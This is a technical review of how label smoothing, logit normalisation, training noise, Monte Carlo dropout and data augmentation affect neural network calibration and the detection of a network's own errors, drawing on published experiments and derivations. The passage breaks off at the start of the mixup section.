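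In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reran the comparison and reported accuracies. On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered ResNet110's AUROC from 0.901 to 0.814 and its accuracy slightly, from 94.3% to 93.9%. Because accuracy fell too, the drop in AUROC can't be blamed on the network fixing its easy errors and leaving those that are harder to detect. They saw similar harm on ImageNet with two larger networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

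Xia and colleagues isolated the effect of smoothing more carefully by varying only the smoothing strength between runs of the same network. They left out mixup and related methods because these also alter the labels. They trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S-16, a small image transformer, on ImageNet, and DeepLabV3+, which labels every pixel of an image, on Cityscapes street scenes. For ImageNet, they tuned on 10,000 of the standard validation images and measured risk and coverage on the other 40,000.

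Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks answered every case. But as the threshold rose, the smoothed networks soon did worse than the unsmoothed ones, and stronger smoothing widened the gap. With an error limit of 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed network had almost zero coverage, so a user would have to pass nearly every image to a person.

In one Cityscapes scene, both the ordinary and the label-smoothed DeepLabV3+ networks labelled part of a pavement as road, but the ordinary network ranked those pixels as much less certain. A driving system that requests help when confidence is low would have been more likely to catch the mistake with the ordinary network.

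The pattern also appeared in smaller tests on CIFAR-100, film reviews and two tables of customer data, though it was weaker on the tables. The tables are weak evidence about the size of the effect in practice, because the networks trained on them made few errors, which made their risk-coverage curves imprecise, and because the two-class tests used an unusually strong setting of a = 0.6.

### Uneven pressure on the top logit

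Unlike the perfect learner, a real network fits some inputs well and others badly. Xia and colleagues studied how smoothing affects such a network's logits during training. They used the gradient of the loss with respect to a logit, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that logit increases. Training lowers the loss, so a positive gradient pushes the logit down and a negative one pushes it up.

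Let $p_k$ be the true probability of class k and $q_k$ the probability that the network gives it. For ordinary cross-entropy, averaged over the labels an input could have, the gradient on logit k is

$$q_k - p_k$$

It is zero when the network's probability is right. Smoothing replaces $p_k$ with the smoothed target, so the gradient becomes

$$q_k - (1-a)\,p_k - \frac{a}{K}$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves what smoothing adds, which Xia and colleagues call the suppression gradient:

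$$a\,p_k - \frac{a}{K}$$

The network's own output has dropped out, and only the true probability remains. For the class that the network predicts, the true probability is one minus the chance of error, $P_{\text{error}}$. The extra push on the top logit is therefore

$$a\,(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{a}{K}$$

Label smoothing pushes the top logit down most when the prediction is likely to be right. The a/K term is the same for every logit, so it does not affect the softmax probabilities.

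In a task with 1,000 classes and label smoothing of a = 0.1, a network could classify two photographs with the same confidence, 0.90, even though its prediction has a 5% chance of being wrong on one and a 60% chance on the other.

| Chance of error | Gradient on top logit, ordinary training | Gradient with smoothing | Added by smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.050 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| 60% | 0.500 | 0.540 | 0.040 |

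Ordinary training raises the confidence of the safer prediction, because 0.90 is below its true chance of being correct, 0.95. Smoothing lowers it instead. Ordinary training already pushes the risky prediction's confidence down strongly, and smoothing adds less than half as much downward pressure there as it does on the safer one. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing therefore lowers the safer prediction's confidence more than the risky one's, which makes the two harder to tell apart. This added pressure is proportional to a, the smoothing strength, which fits the finding that stronger smoothing does more harm.

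Smoothing also pushes down the right answer on the risky photograph. If the missing 60% belongs to a single other class, smoothing adds 0.060 to that class's gradient and 0.040 to the predicted class's, so it pushes the likelier answer down harder than the mistaken one.

The contrast is starker with actual one-hot labels. Smoothing adds a − a/K, or 0.0999 in this example, when the network's top class is the labelled one, but only −a/K, or −0.0001, when it is not.

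Zhou and colleagues reach the same expression by another route. They rewrite the part of the loss that smoothing adds as a penalty on the labelled class's logit:

$$a\,\Bigl(z_{\text{label}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k\Bigr)$$

They then split this penalty into two parts. The first involves the logits below the labelled one and restrains overconfidence. The second involves any logits above it, which exist only when the network is wrong, and widens the gap between the wrong answer and the right one. Differentiating the penalty gives the suppression gradient for one-hot labels, so the two analyses agree algebraically and are not separate evidence.

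Their ablation switches parts of the loss on and off. With only the restraining part, DeiT-Small's accuracy on ImageNet was 76.0%, almost the same as with full smoothing. With only the error-widening part, it was 73.6%, slightly below ordinary training. The error-widening part seems harmful, but removing it from full smoothing raised accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

### How well the explanation holds up

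The gradient analysis concerns training, but the damage appears on images the network has never seen, so Xia and colleagues used held-out ImageNet photographs to look for signs of the uneven pressure. They compared the top logits of right and wrong predictions that had about the same softmax confidence. In the ordinary ResNet-50, the two groups had similar top logits. In the smoothed one, the wrong predictions tended to have higher top logits, as expected from the analysis if smoothing had pushed those logits down less. The other networks showed the same difference, though less clearly.

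This is good evidence that smoothing affects the logits of unseen images, but weaker evidence that the uneven gradients are the whole cause. Zhu and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that many networks end up classifying almost every training image correctly. With one-hot labels, smoothing then adds nearly the same push to every top logit in the training set, so little unevenness remains. By that reasoning, the effect should be mild on CIFAR-10, which networks can fit almost perfectly, but CIFAR-10 had the largest losses in the table above.

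The unevenness of early training may have a lasting effect. The tight clusters that Müller and colleagues observed may also contribute. If smoothing draws all images of a class to nearly the same point inside the network, the network may assign about as much confidence to a new image that lands in the wrong cluster as to one that belongs there. ImageNet is harder to fit, so the gradient account is probably a better explanation there than on CIFAR-10.

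The 2024 paper attributes the damage to grouping loss, the hidden variation in accuracy among answers with the same confidence. According to the paper, many calibration methods lower confidence on the whole set of examples, which erases information about which ones are hard. The confidences of right and wrong answers overlapped more in the ResNet110 trained with label smoothing than under ordinary training. The paper's explanation fits the results but is less specific than the gradient account, because it does not derive which answers will lose the most confidence.

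### Restoring the ranking with logit normalisation

If errors in a smoothed network have unusually high top logits, the logits contain information about those errors that the softmax confidence lacks. Logit normalisation uses this information, although it was not designed for label smoothing. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) investigated why some very accurate ImageNet classifiers were so bad at detecting their own mistakes. They tested many ways of turning logits into a ranking score on 84 released networks.

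In an extreme case, EfficientNet-V2-XL's error rate on accepted images was at least 5% at every threshold, and at low coverage it even rose as the threshold became stricter. After normalisation, without any retraining, the same network could classify 55.3% of the images with a 2% error rate.

The calculation subtracts the average logit $\mu$ from every logit and divides the largest result by a measure of the size of them all:

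$$s = \frac{\max_k\,(z_k - \mu)}{\bigl(\sum_k |z_k - \mu|^p\bigr)^{1/p}}$$

The score s replaces the softmax confidence for ranking predictions and leaves the predicted class unchanged. The user chooses the exponent p by searching for the value that gives the best risk-coverage curve on labelled held-out data. Xia and colleagues tried whole numbers from 1 to 8, and 5 was the best for one smoothed ResNet-50. Since s is not a probability, a user who needs calibrated confidence has to compute it separately.

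A simplified example with 1,000 classes shows how s can separate two answers with about the same softmax confidence. In the first case, the top logit is 9 and all the others are 0. In the second, the top logit is 12, one other logit is 9.9, and the rest are 0. The top class gets a softmax confidence of about 0.89 in both cases. The remaining probability is spread thinly over 999 classes in the first case, while nearly all of it goes to one class in the second. With p = 5, s is about 1.00 in the first case and 0.94 in the second, so normalisation ranks the second answer as less certain even though its top logit is higher.

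Xia and colleagues prove a general version of this for positive logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the ratio of the largest logit to their overall magnitude. Subtracting the average would cancel a shift that was exactly equal across logits, but in a network with many classes the average stays near zero and only the leading logits vary much. They also found that among predictions with similar softmax confidence from a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing, s generally fell as the top logit rose.

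In a smoothed network, predictions with higher top logits are disproportionately errors, so this correction moves errors down the ranking. It brought the smoothed networks' risk-coverage curves close to those of the ordinary networks, and the smoothed networks kept their slightly better accuracy at full coverage. The ordinary networks gained almost nothing, because their right and wrong answers have similar top logits at a given confidence. Cattelan and Silva also found networks that did not benefit and recommend keeping the softmax confidence for those.

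Smoothing had therefore removed much of the information about likely errors from the top softmax probability, but the full set of logits still contained it. The full set of softmax probabilities would work as well, because their logarithms differ from the logits only by a constant, which subtracting the average removes. A system that stores only its top probability cannot recover this information.

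Normalisation did not solve the problem everywhere. In one Cityscapes scene, a large misclassified area remained among the most confident pixels, although the ordinary network was also confidently wrong there. A better ranking also does not restore the information about similarities between classes that Müller and colleagues found missing. Zhou and colleagues tested how useful the internal features of ImageNet networks were for another task by training a simple classifier on them to recognise CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 81.4% with features from ordinary training and 74.6% with features from label smoothing.

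Normalising the logits during training is a different method, and it had the opposite effect in the 2024 tests, lowering ResNet110's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.849 to 0.796.

### What the repair says about released networks

Cattelan and Silva found that once each network used the confidence score that suited it best, its accuracy almost entirely determined how well it performed at selective classification. The poor performers had mostly been using the wrong score. Xia and colleagues checked public training code and found label smoothing in the recipes for EfficientNet, DeiT, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, all of which include networks that had done badly, and they suggest smoothing as one cause. These networks also differ in design, data and other training methods, so the comparison is less conclusive than Xia and colleagues' controlled runs. But smoothing is so common on ImageNet that some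 papers do not mention using it, and someone who downloads a network may not know that its confidence needs correcting.

The search for p needs labelled examples, but Cattelan and Silva got large improvements with no more than one per class. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that, without labels, the method still cannot identify in advance which networks need it. The paper gives the example of LIRICAL, a program that ranks possible rare diseases for a patient and reports the same ranking as both likelihood ratios and probabilities. With likelihood ratios, the gap between the top two diseases was a slightly better guide to when to trust the answer than the top score alone. With probabilities, the gap was a much worse guide, because most of the top probabilities were close to the upper limit, and in 28% of cases the gap was numerically zero.

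If a network's probabilities were all true, no other score would be better than its top probability for deciding which answers to accept. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) derives a related result by treating acceptance as a statistical test between right and wrong predictions, and interprets the gap between the two largest logits as another approximation to the ideal test. Normalisation is useful because real networks, especially smoothed ones, do not produce true probabilities.

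### Calibration that helps detect errors

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) disagree that calibration and error detection conflict. Responding to the 2022 results in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, they argue that a suitable calibration method can improve error detection. They blame the apparent conflict on methods that treat every network as overconfident and so make many predictions underconfident. They propose temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each class, higher where the network is overconfident and lower where it is underconfident.

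The critics tested their method with a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, by passing the images with the least certain predictions to experts and measuring accuracy on the rest. Only their method and ordinary temperature scaling beat the uncalibrated network, and their method did better than ordinary scaling when the experts took between 15% and 40% of the images. The smoothed network had the highest accuracy when no images went to experts, but fell behind once the experts took 5%. The critics' own result therefore supports what Zhu and colleagues and Xia and colleagues found about the harm from smoothing.

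The remaining disagreement is mostly about repair after training. In the 2024 paper, a single temperature fitted on held-out data lowered AUROC by 0.002 to 0.018 across six combinations of network and dataset. Even a temperature chosen on the test data raised it by no more than about 0.002. A single temperature can do little to improve a ranking, whereas separate temperatures can move whole classes up or down relative to one another. Ao and colleagues also ranked predictions by the spread of all the probabilities instead of the top probability alone, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Their claim that calibration can help in certain tasks is compatible with the finding that most popular methods do not help.

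### Changes to the training itself

An engineer who controls the training could try to remove the uneven pressure by setting a to a negative value, which would push likely errors down relative to likely successes. Xia and colleagues show why this is risky. With ten classes and a = −0.1, the target becomes 1.09 for the right class and −0.01 for each of the others. No softmax output can match that target, and the loss can fall without limit as the probabilities of the wrong classes approach zero. The researchers could not get training runs stable enough to test the idea.

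Zhou and colleagues' method, MaxSup, penalises the network's largest logit whether or not it belongs to the labelled class. In the earlier example with 1,000 classes, it would add about 0.0999 to the gradient on every top logit, including those of wrong answers. DeiT-Small reached 76.1% accuracy with MaxSup, slightly higher than with ordinary smoothing. Features learned with MaxSup also transferred to CIFAR-10, with 81.0% accuracy. According to the gradient analysis, penalising right and wrong answers equally should damage the ranking less. But the main experiments measure accuracy, transfer to other tasks and ECE, so they don't show whether a user could reject more of the errors.

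Zhu and colleagues instead look for flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. They report that combining two techniques for finding them improved both calibration and error detection. But flat minima may not be enough to offset smoothing. Xia and colleagues trained their image transformer with sharpness-aware minimisation, a common method for finding flat minima, and smoothing still made its ranking worse.

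*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) makes abstention part of training. It starts from networks with an extra output that learns which cases to accept. Earlier researchers found that the ordinary softmax confidence of such networks was often a better basis for this choice than the extra output. The paper reports that its loss improves both calibration and selective prediction. Like the focal-loss result for ResNet110, this suggests that the conflict between the two comes from particular training methods, not from calibration itself.

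## Random noise in inputs, weights and activations

Noise injection and dropout draw fresh random numbers at each training step, unlike label smoothing, which gives every example of a class the same softened label. Most engineers use this randomness only in training, as a regulariser, so the finished network gives one answer per input. Some also keep it on at prediction time, run each input through the network many times and treat the spread of the answers as uncertainty. The two uses need separate evidence, because noise that improves accuracy may still produce an uninformative spread.

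### Input noise as a penalty on slope

Suppose a network learns a function f from examples with input x and target y, and training adds a small random number ε to x, with mean zero and variance σ². For small ε,

$$f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon f'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 f''(x)$$

Putting this into the squared error and averaging over the noise gives

$$(f(x)-y)^2 \;+\; \sigma^2 f'(x)^2 \;+\; \sigma^2\,(f(x)-y)\,f''(x)$$

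The last term averages to zero when f(x) equals the average target at x, which is roughly true near the best fit. This leaves the ordinary error plus a penalty on the squared slope. With σ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.09 for a slope of 3 and 0.01 for a slope of 1, so training pushes the network towards the flatter function if both fit the data about equally well. Chris Bishop established this link between noise and regularisation in 1995.

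With cross-entropy, the same expansion gives a different penalty. In a two-class problem where the logit is roughly linear near x, the penalty is ½σ²q(1 − q) times the squared slope of the logit, where q is the predicted probability of either class. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 at q = 0.5 but about 0.01 at q = 0.99, so small input noise penalizes the slope least where the classifier is already very confident.

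Both versions of the penalty apply only at or near the training inputs, so neither contains any information about where the data stop. In a region without examples, there is no error or penalty, and the function depends on the network's design and what it learned elsewhere. Suppose all the training inputs lie between −2 and 2, and noise lowers the slope of a straight-line logit through the origin from 3 to 2. At x = 1, confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.88, which may well improve calibration. At x = 10, far from any example, confidence is above 0.99999999 with either slope.

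### Thirteen kinds of noise compared

The broadest comparison of training noise comes from Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Noise*. They tested thirteen kinds:

- In the inputs: Gaussian noise, random cropping and flipping, AugMix (random chains of image edits), and ODS, which shifts an input in directions chosen to vary the network's output.
- In the labels, or in inputs and labels together: label smoothing, mixup, and a version of mixup for numerical targets.
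- In the activations (the outputs of hidden units): dropout and Gaussian noise.
- In the weights: Gaussian noise and DropConnect, which switches off single connections instead of whole units.
- In the training process: Gaussian noise in the gradients, and a periodic shrinking and shaking of all the weights.

The tasks were classification and regression on images and tabular data, and classification of texts. For each dataset, the researchers first tuned the learning rate and weight decay of a network without noise and kept those settings fixed. For each kind of noise, they then ran 50 tuning trials, chose the setting with the lowest negative log-likelihood (the cross-entropy loss) on validation data, and trained the network with it three more times. They turned the noise off during testing.

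AugMix, cropping and flipping, and dropout had the best average ranks on image classification. Mixup and label smoothing improved accuracy but not calibration on familiar data. To test the networks under changed conditions, the researchers applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as snow, fog and blur, at five strengths. They also tested the networks trained on TinyImageNet on black-and-white sketches of the same 200 classes. The table shows some of the results, with error in percent and ECE in percentage points.

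| Noise in training | CIFAR-10 ECE, familiar | CIFAR-10 ECE, corrupted | TinyImageNet error, familiar | TinyImageNet ECE, familiar | TinyImageNet ECE, corrupted | TinyImageNet ECE, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 16.4 | 54.2 | 16.4 | 10.1 | 8.7 |
| Gaussian, inputs | 4.2 | 16.7 | 53.3 | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Gaussian, activations | 5.5 | 18.8 | 54.0 | 14.8 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Gaussian, weights | 6.5 | 21.5 | 54.2 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
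| DropConnect | 4.9 | 17.0 | 54.3 | 15.5 | 10.1 | 7.8 |
| Dropout | 4.5 | 18.9 | 43.3 | 10.3 | 20.1 | 34.7 |
| Cropping and flipping | 1.9 | 15.9 | 39.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 18.1 |
| AugMix | 1.2 | 6.3 | 42.5 | 4.9 | 15.8 | 20.1 |
| Mixup | 5.4 | 7.3 | 54.0 | 16.3 | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Label smoothing | 5.1 | 9.5 | 52.5 | 29.5 | 16.6 | 5.3 |

Gaussian noise in the inputs barely changed anything here. That seems to conflict with earlier work by Alexander Camuto, cited by Ferianc and colleagues, which found that Gaussian noise in inputs and activations improves calibration. The strength of the noise may explain part of the difference, because tuning was limited to standard deviations of at most 0.1, which keeps the slope penalty small. But in the regression tests on tabular data, with the same limit, Gaussian noise in the weights, activations or inputs was among the most useful kinds.

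Dropout's results are the most troubling. On TinyImageNet, it reduced both error and ECE on familiar images, but it doubled ECE on corrupted images and quadrupled it on sketches, to 35 points. The network classified only about 12% of the sketches correctly, so most of that calibration error must be overconfidence. If nearly all of it is, the network's average confidence on the sketches was about 47%.

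A low ECE on the sketches is not necessarily a good sign either. Label smoothing had the lowest ECE on sketches but the highest on familiar images. The simplest explanation is that the smoothed network's confidence was low on all images, far too low for the photographs, which it classified with 47.5% accuracy, but about right for the sketches, which it mostly got wrong.

Across the image datasets, improvements in error generally persisted on corrupted images, but most improvements in ECE did not. Ferianc and colleagues compared the methods' rankings on familiar and corrupted data using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on the order of every pair of methods and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Tau averaged 0.86 for error, 0.81 for likelihood and 0.50 for ECE. Ignoring ties, two methods kept their order about 93% of the time on error but only 75% of the time on ECE. On TinyImageNet,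 tau for ECE was 0.12, so the ranking on familiar images was almost useless for predicting which method would be best calibrated on corrupted ones.

Likelihood held up better partly because it also rewards accuracy. With dropout, the network classified more of the corrupted TinyImageNet images correctly, so its negative log-likelihood on them improved from 3.90 to 3.69 even as ECE doubled. Someone choosing between dropout and no noise by likelihood would therefore choose dropout and get probabilities that matched the network's accuracy less closely.

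Combining methods had similar side effects. On CIFAR-10, AugMix with cropping and flipping cut the error from 12.0% to 4.8% and ECE from 4.0 to 1.3 points. On TinyImageNet, the same combination had an ECE of 4.0 points on familiar images and 25.1 on sketches. Adding dropout barely changed the error on familiar images but raised ECE to 13.1 points on familiar images and 39.5 on sketches.

The results on tabular data were more encouraging. Almost all kinds of noise improved ECE in classification, and the rankings stayed similar when the data was disturbed, with a tau of 0.90 for ECE. But the researchers deliberately kept the disturbances mild, so that a simple classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example still gave its original answer more than 99% of the time. On text, dropout, label smoothing and ODS did best, but the researchers did not test on changed data.

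These experiments measured calibration in more settings than earlier ones, but they did not measure AUROC or selective risk, so they don't show directly whether any kind of noise makes wrong answers easier to identify. The image networks trained without noise also lacked the cropping and flipping that most image training includes, so adding noise to a standard training recipe should bring smaller gains.

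### Monte Carlo dropout

A network trained with dropout normally uses all its units at prediction time. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed to go on dropping units at random. In Monte Carlo dropout, one runs the same input through the network T times, each time with a different random set of units switched off. The average of the outputs $\hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_T$ is the prediction. For a numerical target, the variance is

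$$\frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^2 - \Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t\Bigr)^2$$

where 1/τ is a constant allowance for noise in the data and the rest is the spread between passes. The method needs no retraining, and ten passes can be enough for a reasonable estimate.

The method is appealing because of its claimed connection to Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution over all possible weights and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. It then averages the predictions of all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability, rather than relying on one set of weights. Uncertainty is high where many functions fit the data and their predictions differ. The exact calculation is infeasible for a large network, so researchers often use variational inference, which picks a simpler family of distributions and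 finds the member closest to the posterior, as measured by KL divergence.

Gal and Ghahramani chose a family in which random columns of each weight matrix are zero, as in dropout, and the others keep their learned values. They showed that minimising the divergence leads to the usual dropout training loss with weight decay. On this reading, anyone who had trained with dropout had already done approximate Bayesian inference. The model being approximated is a deep Gaussian process, which stacks Gaussian processes in layers. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and with common settings its spread is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere.

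Their experiments gave some support. In one, they rotated an image of the digit 1. At some intermediate angles the network classified it as a 5, but the softmax output for that class ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over 100 passes. In another, they trained networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements and extended the predictions beyond the last date. Ordinary dropout gave a confident but senseless value. The spread of Monte Carlo dropout's predictions grew with distance from the data in networks with ReLU units, whose output can grow without limit, but stayed bounded with tanh units, whose output levels off. Gal and Ghahramani attribute this to the two networks approximating different Gaussian processes.

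Monte Carlo dropout had a better average test likelihood than two specialised Bayesian methods on each of ten standard regression datasets. This is weaker evidence about the spread than it seems, because the drop rates were only 0.05 or 0.005 and the researchers tuned τ on validation data. A well-chosen 1/τ improves the likelihood but adds the same variance to every prediction, so it cannot show which predictions are doubtful. On the Boston housing data, setting the drop rate to zero worsened the log-likelihood from −2.46 to −2.59, but it also made the predictions themselves worse.

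### The objection from a fixed drop rate

A single weight is enough to show the main difficulty. Let the network's output be wx, and let dropout remove it with probability r. Standard software divides the output by 1 − r whenever it stays, to keep the average at wx. The output is then 0 with probability r and wx/(1 − r) otherwise, and its variance is

$$\frac{(wx)^2}{1-r} - (wx)^2 = (wx)^2\,\frac{r}{1-r}$$

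For wx = 1 and r = 0.15, the dropout variance is about 0.18, a standard deviation of 0.42. The formula does not include the number of training examples. When estimating an average from n measurements with a noise variance of 1 and no strong prior, the Bayesian variance is about 1/n. It falls from 0.1 after ten measurements to 0.0001 after 10,000, while the dropout variance is 0.18 in both cases.

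The variance from dropout is part of the average squared error, so training shrinks the weight to reduce it. If the target is 1, the best value of wx is 1 − r, or 0.85, and the variance becomes 0.13. This doesn't help, because the variance still does not depend on n.

Ian Osband made this argument in a 2016 workshop paper. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected his calculation of the best weights and extended the analysis. For a layer of K equal weights with an average output of m and a drop rate of r, the variance of the output is close to m²r/(K(1 − r)), which doesn't depend on the amount of data or how noisy they are. In a test with 500 weights, targets around 10 and a drop rate of 0.2, the formula gives a variance of 0.050. The measured variance was 0.058 when the targets had a standard deviation of 1 and 0.076 when they had a standard deviation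 of 10. The variance of the targets was a hundred times larger in the second case, but the measured variance rose by only about a third, which Verdoja and Kyrki attributed to sampling noise.

In this simple model, the variance depends on the size of the output, so a prediction of 293 kelvin would get about 215 times the variance of the same temperature written as 20 degrees Celsius. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a larger network with several layers on noisy data whose average was the same for every input. When the last layer had a bias, a constant that dropout does not change, training set the bias to that average and the weights to zero, so the predictions had no spread at all.

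The formula also suggests another interpretation of the carbon dioxide experiment. In a ReLU network, the signals can grow as the input moves away from the data, and the dropout spread grows with them. Tanh units cap the signals and therefore the spread. Both effects would occur wherever the inputs are large, whether or not the network had seen examples there.

A wider spread also doesn't always mean lower confidence in classification. Suppose 100 equal units all push a logit in the same direction and r = 0.5. The average logit is then ten times its standard deviation, however large the input is, so almost every pass gives the same class. If 55 units push one way and 45 the other, the average is only about as large as the standard deviation, and roughly one pass in six gives the other class. In this example, Monte Carlo dropout measures conflict between units. Conflict is a plausible sign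 of an ambiguous input, such as a half-rotated digit, but an unfamiliar input that drives the units in the same direction would get a confident answer.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) generalised the objection. In a network of any design, copying every example in the dataset leaves the average loss unchanged, so the best weights and the dropout spread stay the same too. The proof assumes a fixed drop rate and fixed regularisation. In Gal and Ghahramani's theory, weight decay should weaken as the data grow, so the weights could change. But weaker weight decay allows larger weights, which tend to increase the spread at a fixed drop rate.

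### Learned drop rates

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed dropout rate is a problem, because the network can then reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, which it needs to fit the data. They call this a degeneracy and propose learning the rate together with the weights. Since a unit is either on or off, training has no smooth function to differentiate, so they replace the switch with a random number between 0 and 1 that is usually close to 0 or 1.

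The training objective is the average loss on the data plus a second term divided by the number of examples, N. Part of this term favours randomness and pulls the dropout rate towards 0.5. This pull is strong when there are few examples. It fades as N grows, and the rate falls because dropout increases the loss on the data. In a test on a straight line with added noise, the learned rates were near 0.5 in all layers with 10 examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. As the number of examples grew, the spread between passes shrank and the separate estimate of the noise in the data approached its true value.

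A learned rate therefore partly answers the objection about duplicated data, because uncertainty now falls as data is added. The size of the fall is less convincing. At fixed weights, lowering r from 0.5 to 0.2 halves the standard deviation in the one-weight formula, whereas a thousandfold increase in data should cut the uncertainty about a straight line by a factor of about 32. The weights can also change, so the real reduction may have been larger than half, but the change in rate alone could not have produced a reduction of the right size.

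*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, proves that in linear regression the best dropout rate falls to zero as the amount of data grows without limit. It also reports mixed results from choosing the rate this way in deep networks. For one setting of the noise constant, a rate of 0.5 scored better than no dropout on the training objective but gave a worse likelihood on test data. Osband and colleagues reply in their 2018 paper that learning the rate eventually improves the approximation, without guaranteeing how fast it improves or how close it is to the exact Bayesian answer.

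The method also has a limit that more data cannot remove. It learns one rate per layer and applies it to every input, so the rate can reflect how many examples there are but cannot be higher in a region where examples are missing.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that dropout changes the Bayesian model instead of approximating it. They fitted a curve made of ten fixed shapes with adjustable weights, a problem whose exact posterior is known. Dropout can switch each weight on or off, so it produces 1,024 possible curves. The true curve was not among them, so dropout gave it zero probability, and the divergence from the true posterior was infinite. This criterion is harsh, because any approximation by a finite set of points would fail it, even a very fine grid. A more practical objection is that dropout produces its curves by setting fitted weights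 to zero, not by looking for other curves that fit the data.

### Gaps in the data

A gap in the middle of the data is a better test of uncertainty than the far end of a curve, because inputs in the gap are no larger than those elsewhere. Osband, Blundell and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), using twenty noisy points from a wavy function with no inputs between 0.6 and 0.8. Dropout predicted values far outside the range of the data in the gap, and the spread of its predictions shrank almost to zero where there were data, despite the noise. The researchers got more sensible results from networks with separate random starting weights, each trained on its own random resample of the data. They attributed the difference to dropout making only local changes around one fitted network, while separately trained networks can arrive at different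 functions.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, repeated the test more carefully. They trained on 15, 50 or 150 points from a curve, with none in the middle. They compared Monte Carlo dropout at a fixed rate of 0.15 with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights they sampled from the posterior by a slow but more exact method. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network both had narrow spreads near the data and wide ones in the gap and beyond the ends. The dropout spread was nearly the same everywhere, and noisier data widened it by a similar amount in all regions. This pattern held across four random starts, although the predictions changed.

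A second test used a function of two variables, with a circular hole in the training data. The dropout network had 10,000 examples and the Gaussian process had 500, which gave them a similar fit outside the hole. Inside the hole, the dropout network's errors were large, but the spread of its predictions was no wider than outside.

The tests used small regression problems and networks with two hidden layers, of 32 units in the first test and 124 in the second, and the researchers say that rejecting the method entirely would take further experiments. The comparison also somewhat favours the Gaussian process, because the kind they used is built so that its spread widens away from the data. The Bayesian network is a fairer benchmark, although it used tanh units and the dropout network used ReLU units. The nearly constant spread is what we would expect from the one-weight calculation. The experiments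 did not include a learned drop rate, but a single learned rate for each layer would be unlikely to change the shape of the spread.

Djupskås and colleagues recovered much of the missing pattern by combining the predictions of dropout networks trained from different random starting weights. The networks agreed near the data and differed in the gap. When they trained the networks without dropout, the combined spread looked even more like the Bayesian results. Most of the useful variation therefore came from the random starting weights, which also vary in an ordinary ensemble.

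Random starts do not guarantee disagreement, however. If every target in the data is zero, all the networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, even where they have no data. In the 2018 paper, Osband and colleagues add a different random network to each member of an ensemble and never train it. Each member learns to make the sum of its own output and the fixed network's output match the data. The sums agree where there are examples, and the fixed networks help them differ elsewhere. For linear models with Gaussian noise, if each member also trains on its own noisy copy of the targets, the members are exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. This method requires training several networks, which Monte Carlo dropout avoids.

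## Blended and transformed training examples

Engineers usually train image networks on altered photographs, which they crop, mirror, distort or blend together. This practice is called data augmentation, and its effect on the network's confidence depends largely on whether the label changes too. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so its label stays one-hot. A blend of a cat and a dog usually gets a label that splits the probability between the two classes, and training on such labels lowers confidence much as label smoothing does.

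### Transformations that keep the label

Random cropping and flipping give the network a slightly different version of each photograph on every pass through the data, which makes the exact pixels harder to memorise. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) puts a photograph through three separate chains of one to three random edits, such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels. It averages the three results with random weights, then blends that average with the original in a random proportion. Everything in the final image comes from one photograph, so the label stays the same.

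AugMix also changes the loss. The program makes two altered versions of each photograph and adds a penalty when the network's predictions for the original and the two versions, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, disagree. With M as their average, the penalty is a multiple of

$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl[\text{KL}(p_1\|M) + \text{KL}(p_2\|M) + \text{KL}(p_3\|M)\bigr]$$

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original but 0.6 on both altered versions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the three predictions is then 0.054. It would be zero if all three were 0.9 or all three were 0.6, so penalising it does not push confidence toward any particular level. The penalty lowers confidence on the original only when the network is less sure of the altered versions, which is a sensible reason for doubt.

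Hendrycks and colleagues excluded from training any edit that resembled the corruptions in their test sets. Average error across four networks fell from 29.0% to 12.5% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and from 55.6% to 38.3% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. They also report lower calibration error on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

### Blends that change the label

Mixup combines two randomly chosen training examples. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, draw a random weight λ between 0 and 1 and apply it to both the images and their one-hot labels:

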